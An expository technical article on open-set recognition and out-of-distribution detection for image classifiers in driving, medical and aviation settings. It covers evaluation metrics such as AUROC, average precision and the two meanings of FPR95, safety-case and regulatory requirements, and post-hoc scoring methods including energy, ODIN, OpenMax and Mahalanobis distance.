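# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in safety-critical vision, and what the benchmarks measure

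## Unknown inputs, and how their detection is scored

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection let a machine-learning system reject inputs of a kind absent from its training data. Both developed around image classifiers, which are neural networks that learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Engineers want them most in driving, medical imaging and face recognition, where a confident wrong label can cause harm.

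An ordinary classifier relies on the closed-set assumption that every input at test time belongs to a class seen in training. Its last step, softmax, converts raw outputs into probabilities over the known classes that add up to 1, so some known class gets the highest probability whatever the picture shows. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wrote that such classifiers often "fail silently". When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, it returned a digit with an average probability of 91%.

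The closed-set assumption fails on a street when cargo falls off a lorry. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a driving dataset with laser scans and camera images, uses 19 known classes, and closed-set software will give a ladder lying in the road one of those 19 labels. In a hospital, a network that sorts brain scans into healthy, stroke and one type of tumour will label an abscess as one of the three. Face search compares a photograph, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people. If the person in the photograph is not enrolled, the best match will be the wrong person.

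### Two research fields with one aim

Face recognition researchers met the problem early, because no watch list contains everyone who walks past a camera. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to evaluation work by Phillips and colleagues, in which a similarity score had to reach an operating threshold before the system could report a match, and to Li and Wechsler, who pointed out that some probes have no match in the gallery. That earlier work concerned how to run a test, while the 2013 paper gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition as classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. To the usual training error it added a penalty, open space risk, for giving known labels to regions far from any training example.

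They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is, from the number of classes in training, in testing and on the list of targets to recognise:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The formula is flawed because it can give an openness below zero, as it does with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) presents this example and replaces the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes, which gives about 0.11 for the same case. Both versions depend only on the number of classes, so five unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones produce the same openness as five that look nothing like them, although the similar ones are much harder to reject.

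Classifiers that can decline to answer predate open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. Geng and colleagues distinguish this reject option from open-set recognition because it still works under the closed-set assumption, with the system declining when an input could belong to either of two known classes. *Learning and the Unknown* states that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system. A rule that declines only low-confidence answers can catch an uncertain input, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, but it would accept the unknown noise image that was classified as a digit with 91% confidence.

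The second field began with Hendrycks and Gimpel, whom *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They asked whether one can predict that a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Hendrycks and Gimpel's lasting contribution was a way to run experiments without collecting new data. They trained a network on one public dataset and took the unknown inputs from another. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, the unknown images were scenes from the SUN dataset. For handwritten digits, they were letters and characters from other writing systems. Hundreds of papers followed this pattern.

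The two fields therefore differ more in their tests than in their goals. According to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), OOD detection researchers train one network on a whole dataset and test it against several other datasets, while open-set recognition researchers split a single dataset, for example into six CIFAR-10 classes for training and four as unknowns, and train a new network for each split. Open-set recognition also requires the system to classify every accepted input correctly, while OOD detection scores only the decision to accept or reject. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD* (2022) calls the evaluation protocol the only difference between the fields and describes the gap as shrinking. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that do well on one field's tests tend to do well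 on the other's.

The choice of protocol still affects what a score means. When one dataset is split into known and unknown classes, all the images share the same cameras, resolution and editing, so a detector has to respond to their content. If the unknown images come from a different dataset, a detector can score well by responding only to differences in look. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to that benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) dropped two popular sets of unknown images because obvious resizing artefacts made them trivial to detect. They also criticise splitting a single dataset, because it leaves few classes on either side and so represents real use poorly.

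Both protocols share a difficulty that Scheirer and colleagues acknowledged at the outset. The person who builds a test knows its "unknown" classes and has only kept them out of training. A detection score therefore measures performance only on the unknowns that person selected.

### What counts as unknown

Researchers distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the input shows a class absent from training. For example, if a network that knows only cats and dogs is shown an airplane, every label it can output is wrong. In covariate shift, the class is known but the image looks different, for example because of night, fog or another scanner. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cartoons in place of photographs, where the correct label stays the same.

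Wang and colleagues define the two shifts in terms of probabilities, where $X$ is the image and $C$ is its class. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$, the mix of images, but leaves $P(C \mid X)$, the chance of each class given the image, as it was in training. They define semantic shift as the reverse, a change in $P(C \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ unchanged. This definition is awkward if taken literally, because a new kind of object nearly always brings new-looking images and so changes $P(X)$ as well. In practice, people check whether the correct label is on the list of known classes.

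When a network trained only on images of dry roads sees a car in snow, the car still belongs to a known class. This is covariate shift, and by the usual reasoning the detector should accept the image. Zhang and colleagues argue the same about a blurry photograph of a dog, which no human annotator would mark as unknown. Under their formal definition, however, a distribution is OOD when nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability, and snow scenes could meet that condition. Detectors do tend to flag such images. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of known classes to the images that detectors should accept in their largest test, the AUROC (a ranking score explained below) of most detectors fell by more than 10%.

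Whether rejecting altered images is a fault depends on how well the classifier labels them. On the same enlarged set, the accuracy of a standard network dropped from about 76% to 54%. A detector that rejected many of the altered images would score poorly on the benchmark, but it would also block many wrong labels. The label test is based on what an ideal classifier could handle, while a safety engineer has to account for the errors of the classifier in the vehicle.

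An overturned lorry is a harder case. "Lorry" is a known class, so the unusual view of its roof or underside is covariate shift, and the correct output is "lorry". But a driving system that assigns this label may then predict that the lorry will move off with the traffic. No class-based definition of an unknown input captures the risk that a correct label can be dangerous.

Builders of street datasets have partly moved to a different criterion for this reason. Yan and colleagues mark an object as an outlier if it falls outside their 19 classes and stands on or right beside the drivable surface. A folding chair in the road counts as unknown, while a bench well away from the road is labelled "other object" and not scored, although the network has learned neither. The rule is sensible for driving, but it mixes novelty with hazard. It also excludes an overturned lorry, because lorries are a known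 class.

Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. In a face search, a stranger who looks like an enrolled person is a near-OOD input, and a photograph of a dog is a far-OOD input. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort unknown images by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection, and they found no clear line between similar and dissimilar meanings across its 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the datasets of unknown images by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "hard for current methods", which makes the finding that near-OOD images are harder partly true by construction.

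### From image to fallback

A safeguard against unknown inputs is a chain, and detection is only its middle. A camera or scanner delivers an image. The network processes it, and a scoring rule boils the result down to one number, most simply the largest softmax probability. The detector compares this number with a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with a score $S(x)$ that rises as the image $x$ looks less familiar and a threshold $\lambda$:

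$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Many scores are instead high for familiar inputs, which only reverses the direction of the comparison. In anomaly segmentation, the task of marking the pixels or laser points that belong to unknown objects, the detector repeats the comparison for every pixel or point in the scene. The system keeps the classifier's label if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as braking the car, sending the scan to a radiologist, or returning "no match" for a face search.

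The detector can reject a known input as unknown, which is a false alarm, or accept an unknown input as known, which is a miss. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The classifier can also mislabel a known input that the detector correctly accepted. Detection metrics do not count that error, and they do not measure whether the rest of the system, such as a vehicle's brakes, worked.

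Scheirer and colleagues note that where to put the threshold depends on the system's requirements and surroundings. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, go further and call it a safety-critical design choice. But the most popular measure in the field doesn't require choosing a threshold.

### AUROC and average precision

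AUROC measures how well a detector separates unknown inputs from known ones. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that the detector rates a random unknown input as more likely to be unknown than a random known input.

Suppose a detector scores six images, with high values meaning "familiar":

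| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | known | known | known | unknown | known | unknown |

Pairing each of the four known images with each of the two unknown ones gives eight pairs. The known images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than both unknown ones, which gives six pairs in the right order. The known image at 0.4 scores higher than the unknown one at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.6. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

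AUROC is conveniently the same whichever group is called "positive". It also does not account for how common each group is, which is a serious omission when hazards are rare. Copying every known image in the example a hundred times leaves AUROC at 0.875, but to catch the unknown image at 0.6, the detector must now also reject a hundred known images at 0.4.

Average precision (AP) registers the change. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unknown, recall is the share of unknown items that the detector flags, and AP averages precision over all levels of recall. Start from the least familiar image in the table. The first unknown item arrives with precision 1, the second with precision 2/3, and their average is 0.83. With the hundredfold copies the second figure becomes 2/102, and AP falls to 0.51. (Papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is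 nearly the same quantity.)

Street-scene benchmarks favour average precision (AP) because unknown objects make up a small share of their data. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), an early example, ranks methods by AP on the grounds that measures based on the ROC curve do not suit such unbalanced data. In the *DriveOSS* test set, each frame has on average about 300 unknown laser points out of many thousands.

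Because of this sensitivity, an AP figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive items in the test set and which group counts as positive. Random guessing gives an AP about equal to that share, so 0.8 is no better than chance when 80% of the items are positive but very good when few are. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit network on a mixture with one known image for every four unknown ones. The detector's AUROC was 91% whichever group was positive, but the area under its precision-recall curve was 98% with the unknown images as positives and 76% with the known ones.

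### The two meanings of FPR95

Many papers also report performance at one fixed threshold, usually as FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of the positive group, then report its error rate on the other group. The positive group can be either the known or the unknown inputs, and the name FPR95 does not indicate which.

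In image classification, the known images are usually the positives, so FPR95 is the probability that a detector misses an unknown image, accepting it as known, when it accepts 95% of the known ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses this definition, as do *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet tests, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). The 2017 paper introduced a detector called ODIN, which cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a set of unknown photographs for one network trained on CIFAR-10.

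Street-scene segmentation reverses this convention, so FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for unknown objects on roads, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measures the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. Yan and colleagues do the same with laser points.

The two readings can give very different values for the same detector and the same six images. With so few images, "95%" has to mean all of them. If the detector must accept all four known images, the threshold has to drop to 0.4. The detector then also accepts the unknown image at 0.6, one of the two unknowns, so FPR95 is 50%. If the detector must instead reject both unknown images, the threshold has to rise just above 0.6. The detector then also rejects the known image at 0.4, one of the four knowns, so FPR95 is 25%.

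The split between the fields is only a tendency. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), a widely used image-classification paper, counts false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues also treat unknown images as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two versions separate names and notes that studies citing one another switch between them without explanation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never state which group is positive, so readers sometimes cannot check the definitions before comparing FPR95 figures from two papers.

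The readings also differ in the data an engineer needs to set the threshold. A stock of ordinary images is enough to find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of unknown objects requires a representative sample of unknown objects, and the detection problem arises because no such sample is available. The street-scene version measures what a safety case needs, which is how many false alarms come with a given level of protection, but it sets the threshold using the test's own anomalies.

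Setting a detector's threshold on known images does not guarantee a consistent detection rate on unknown ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold so that it rejected 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then kept it fixed for three sets of unknown images. ODIN missed 4% of the small object photographs, 11% of the scenes, and 51% of the house numbers. A second detector, SNGP, had the same 5% false-alarm rate but missed 14%, 5% and 5% of the same sets. The false-alarm rate did not indicate that ODIN would do better than SNGP on the objects and much worse on the house numbers.

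They also object that AUROC ignores how far apart the two groups' scores are. A detector that scores every known image 0.51 and every unknown one 0.50 has a perfect AUROC, as does one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but a slight drift in the scores would ruin the first. They propose a measure that rewards wide separation, computed from the two error rates across all thresholds. They acknowledge that it changes when the scores are rescaled, which can widen the gap without changing any decision. It is easier to accept their practical advice, which is to choose one threshold without looking at the final test data, keep it for every set of unknown images, and report both kinds of error.

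## Why safety engineers and regulators ask for rejection

A detector's misses and false alarms matter because engineers have to show that a system is safe before it goes into use. For autonomous systems, they usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how detectors fit into such cases.

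### The safety-case argument

Engineers first write down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work safely. For a car, these might be motorways in daylight with no more than moderate rain. The engineers then work out how each component, such as a pedestrian detector, could contribute to an accident, and derive safety requirements for it. They train and test the component on data meant to represent the ODD, and the results become evidence in the safety case. Every claim in the case therefore depends on the ODD, so if the ODD excludes snow, the case offers no assurance about how the car behaves in snow.

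The data do not cover the whole ODD either. Some situations are too rare to turn up during collection, and others are too expensive or dangerous to stage. Test data collected the same way as the training data will have the same gaps, so testing may not reveal them. Conditions also change after approval. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start producing blurred images, rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

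Something therefore has to detect when the system leaves the ODD, or the part of it that the data cover, and start a fallback. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can do this. Hodge and colleagues argue that automatic detection becomes more important as autonomy increases, because more autonomous systems work in less predictable surroundings.

This argument does not show that an image-based detector is the right tool. A car approved only for motorways can leave its ODD by turning into a side street where every car and pedestrian looks familiar. Checking the car's position against a map would reveal this, but a score computed from the camera image might not.

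### Where the gaps lie

Hodge and colleagues draw nested regions, using a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market as their example. The largest region contains everything the system could encounter in the world. The ODD lies inside it, and the region that the model represents lies inside the ODD and has holes where training failed.

| Where the input lies | Example | Reason for the gap |
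|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese traffic sign | The designers did not intend the car for China |
| Inside the ODD, but poorly covered by data | A rare sign that appears in few training images | The model had too little data to learn it |
| Inside the region the model represents, but not learned | A particular sign that the model gets wrong | The developers chose training settings for the best overall score, and the model missed this sign |

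The review counts all of these as OOD in a broad sense, but a score that measures resemblance to the training images will detect some better than others. It might detect the Chinese sign, although a Chinese prohibition sign can have the same red ring as a European one. Hodge and colleagues call this the feature gap, where two objects differ in meaning but have similar shapes and textures. The rare sign may also look unfamiliar, but because its class is known, a standard benchmark would count rejecting it as a false alarm. The sign that the model failed to learn may appear in many training images, so it would look familiar even when the network mislabelled it. Catching that error would take a monitor that predicts when the network's output is wrong, which researchers have compared with OOD detection in whole-system experiments.

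### The same demand in AI safety research

AI safety researchers made a similar demand of machine learning in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. The researchers were most concerned about confident errors, such as a classifier giving a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. They suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence remains accurate on noisy and accented speech, a case of covariate shift.

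Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2016 baseline paper on OOD detection, returned to the problem with Carlini and colleagues in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). The paper places anomaly detection under monitoring, separate from robustness. On this view, a model need not handle a strange input well as long as it warns an operator or switches to a cautious fallback. The paper is a research agenda and does not set a level of performance for systems in use.

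### Standards for road vehicles

The main standards, laws and guidance for AI in cars, aircraft and medical devices all give developers reasons to detect unfamiliar inputs, but none sets a pass mark for doing so. Only the aviation guidance explicitly calls for an input monitor.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two relevant documents for cars. One is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera and a network can both work as built and still label a ladder in the road as something else. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes this from functional safety, which concerns system failures and has its own series of standards.

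ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and keep watching for problems once vehicles are on the road. They could do both through test driving, simulation and incident reports, even if the car could not reject unfamiliar objects. The standard therefore does not require a detector for such objects, though it implies that one could help lower the remaining risk. Developers set and justify their own targets for acceptable risk. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

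ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements specific to AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of them and includes a worked example. Developers must report any part of the input space where the system fails its safety requirements, set requirements that support safety during operation, and give every test case pass/fail criteria. OOD detection does not appear in any of the listed requirements. The specification has a clause on metrics and threshold design, but developers have to derive the figures for their own vehicle.

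Hawkins's example is a traffic-sign recogniser for British roads. It must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames that show one within 80 metres, and another requirement limits how often it may report a stop sign that isn't there. Hawkins combines these and a requirement on position into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the recogniser must meet across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

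The example does include a form of rejection, in which a pre-processing step can discard images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state. These criteria all concern image quality, so a sharp picture of an unfamiliar object would pass. The training images come from German roads, and the developers remove signs that do not occur in Britain, so the network has no examples of them. The example covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so it is weak evidence about the specification as a whole. But it shows how a developer can set and test a precise target for covariate shift, such as fog, without setting one for recognising that a sign is unknown.

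### Aviation guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more explicit in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. It says developers should give the system the ability "to monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries", in both range and distribution. A range check compares a quantity such as brightness or altitude with fixed limits. An image can pass every range check and still show something absent from the training data, which a distribution check might catch. EASA also asks for an indication of confidence in each output and a record of what the monitors find.

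EASA's guidance is a recommendation, which the agency describes as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The objective on input monitoring sets no metric or pass mark and does not specify how quickly the monitor must react. A developer could look for drift by analysing data from many flights, which would not reject an individual image in time to help the crew. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) identifies the more basic difficulty that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on how to define the ODD of a machine-learning component and trace it through to the neural networks inside.

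A 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, discussed OOD inputs under both safety assessment and run-time monitoring. EASA is now drafting more formal specifications. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and a proposed new issue of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). Public comments on the specifications closed in March, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The new guidance also covers operations where the human user may be remote or absent, so there may be nobody present to notice an input the system cannot handle.

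### The EU AI Act and medical devices

EASA drafted its proposed specifications in response to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, possibly through backup and fail-safe plans. A recital, which helps interpret the law but creates no duties, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or the system leaves set boundaries.

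Rejecting unfamiliar inputs fits that description, but the Act only implies it. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum level. For cars and aircraft, these requirements take effect through sector rules such as EASA's.

Medical-device guidance concentrates on monitoring after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own version in January 2025. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients and monitoring models in real use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends planning how to monitor a device's performance.

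Such monitoring differs from rejecting an individual scan. A hospital that reviews its system's accuracy every month could discover that a new scanner causes errors, but only after some patients had received wrong results. These documents imply a need to notice unfamiliar inputs, but they don't specify a metric or a passing score.

### Detection as safety evidence

A developer who adds a detector still has to show what it contributes to safety. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers instead equate "in-distribution" with safe and "out-of-distribution" with unsafe. In their example, a ground robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its network may become highly uncertain in a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour has no bearing on the task. A detector that stopped the robot there would correctly identify something new but would not improve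 safety. However, if black ceilings lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), the safety case offers no guarantee there, even if the robot would have coped.

Hodge and colleagues warn that a system that is correct 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. At ten images a second, a detector with that error rate would make a wrong decision every ten seconds on average. They consider keeping misses low more important than a high AUROC in safety-critical use, but add that too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

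They advise writing requirements that developers can measure, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Such a requirement is incomplete unless it also specifies the unknown inputs, because a detector as uneven as ODIN could pass or fail depending on which images the tester chose. The review notes that measured performance depends heavily on this choice, and that few standard datasets exist outside image analysis.

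Most research also evaluates the machine-learning component alone, without examining how its errors affect the vehicle or robot. For example, a warning is useless if it arrives after the car should have braked, yet Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer that consider the worst case. The right response can also depend on what caused the warning. A car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen, but a single OOD score does not distinguish them.

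When testing shows that the data cover part of the ODD poorly, engineers currently refine the component's requirements or shrink the ODD. A smaller ODD is easier to cover with data, but a vehicle in the same surroundings will leave it more often, so its safety depends more on detecting when it has left.

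## How a detector turns an image into a score

Most detectors compute an image's score from the classifier's internal values. Just before its last layer, a classifier represents the image as a list of numbers called features, often several hundred or more. The last layer turns the features into logits, one for each known class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A post-hoc score uses any of these values from an already trained network, so engineers can add it to a classifier they cannot retrain.

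The scores below are all high for familiar images, so the detector rejects an image whose score falls below the threshold.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. With $z_k$ as the logit for class $k$ out of $K$ classes:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k p_k$$

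This score uses only the classifier's output and adds almost no computation. Unknown images often get high values too, so the score can separate them from known images only to the extent that known images get higher values.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that the baseline does poorly when many classes look alike. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, for example. A clear photograph of a dog may split the probability among several breeds, which leaves the largest one low and causes a false alarm. They proposed skipping softmax and using the largest logit:

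$$S_{\text{maxlogit}} = \max_k z_k$$

The change raised average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart. It raised the average from 76% to about 86% for a network trained on Places365, which covers 365 kinds of scene.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took it from a class of models that give each input a number called its energy, which is low for inputs like the training data. Its negative is the score:

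$$S_{\text{energy}} = -E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

This expression is a smooth version of the maximum. It is close to the largest logit when one class dominates, and higher when several classes have large logits. Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy and cut a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 (here, the share of unknown images missed) from 51% to 33% across six sets of unknown images. AUROC fell slightly on two of the six sets, although FPR95 improved on both.

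### Level and sharpness

A small example shows how the three scores differ. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces these logits for three images:

| Image | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| B | (2, −4, −5) | 0.997 | 2 | 2.00 |
| C | (8, 7.5, 7) | 0.51 | 8 | 8.68 |

Each logit of image A is exactly 6 higher than the corresponding logit of image B, yet their softmax probabilities are identical. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

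$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit raises the largest logit by $c$. It also raises the energy score by $c$, because $\log(e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}) = c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. No softmax threshold can separate A from B, but a threshold of 5 on either the largest logit or the energy score accepts A and rejects B.

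Image C is like the dog whose breed is unclear. A softmax threshold of 0.9 would reject it, although its largest logit is as high as image A's. Its energy score is the highest of the three images because the score adds together the evidence for similar classes.

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of evidence level and sharpness. Level is how strongly the image matches its best class, $\max_k z_k$. Sharpness is how far that match exceeds the average match across all classes, $\max_k z_k - \text{mean}_k z_k$. Images A and B have the same sharpness, 4.33, but levels of 8 and 2, and images A and C have the same level but different sharpness, so neither quantity can be calculated from the other.

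Real images can behave like A and B. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with an unknown picture of a house number. The photograph had a softmax score of 1.0 and the house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

The link between familiarity and the overall level of an image's logits is less obvious, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to raise the energy score of training images, because it pushes up the logit of the correct class. Wang and colleagues found that known images also produce features of larger magnitude than unknown ones, and larger features generally give larger logits. Trained networks tend to show this pattern, but the loss does not guarantee it for any particular unknown object.

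The distinction also helps explain ODIN, the 2017 detector. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature $T$, before softmax. It also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability, which takes a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to the temperature, which it describes as returning the softmax score to the scale of the logits. An approximation from De la Jara and colleagues makes this more precise. When $T$ is much larger than the spread of the logits,

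$$\max_k \text{softmax}(z/T)_k \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_k z_k - \text{mean}_k z_k\right)$$

With a high temperature, the score therefore varies linearly with sharpness, whereas ordinary softmax squeezes differences in sharpness into values just below 1. The score does not reflect level, so A and B would still tie.

These scores remain standard points of comparison. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tests a new detector against 15 post-hoc methods, including maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and ODIN. Several others change the network's internal values before computing a score. For example, ReAct clips unusually large features, and ASH removes a large share of all features. Another baseline, GradNorm, measures how strongly the network's weights would change if it were trained to give the image equal probabilities for all classes.

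### OpenMax

OpenMax came out of open-set recognition and predates the scores above. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) replaced softmax with a layer with an extra output for "unknown". They had noticed that the logits for related classes rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. If an image has a high hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern, it may not show a hammerhead.

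The method works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a new image, take the classes with the highest logits (ten worked best) and measure the distance to each class average. The fitted distribution converts each distance into a probability $F_k$ that the image lies too far out to belong to class $k$.
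4. Move a matching share of each logit to the unknown class, numbered 0, with weights $a_k$ that shrink for lower-ranked classes:

$$\hat z_k = z_k (1 - a_k F_k), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_k z_k a_k F_k$$

5. Apply softmax to all $K+1$ values. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has the distance term the other way round, so that a more distant image would look less unknown. The formulas here follow the paper's description.)

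Image A has logits (8, 2, 1). If only its top class has a non-zero $F_k$, of 0.9, with a weight of 1, OpenMax moves 7.2 of the 8 to the unknown class and leaves 0.8. The probability of "unknown" is then about 0.99. With softmax, the top class would have had a probability of 0.997, and the image would have been accepted.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 images of unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic pictures built to get a confident label though people see nothing in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, Scheirer and colleagues' penalty for giving known labels to inputs far from the training data. The proof is based on distance between logit vectors, so it does not cover an unknown object whose logits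 resemble those of a known class. They acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject close variants of known classes, such as another species of shark.

OpenMax requires a pass over the training set and has several settings, which its inventors tuned partly on a sample of unknown images. It is historically important, but neither Gursoy and Mansard nor De la Jara and colleagues use it as a baseline.

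### Distances between features

Other detectors measure distance one layer earlier, among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate Gaussian. Each class has its own centre $\mu_k$, but all share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. For an image with features $f(x)$, the score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

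$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \max_k \left[ -(f(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_k) \right]$$

The inverse matrix scales each deviation relative to the normal spread in that direction. If features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in a second, independent direction, a deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction but 16 in the second.

Lee and colleagues improved the basic score by changing the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, and by combining distances from several layers. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the unknowns, the basic score missed 45% of the unknown images when it accepted 95% of known images. The pixel change alone cut this to 8%, the extra layers alone to 9%, and both together to 4%. Most of the published gain therefore comes from additions that need more computation and tuning. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights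 by training a small detector on validation samples, though they also report a way to tune the method without unknown images.

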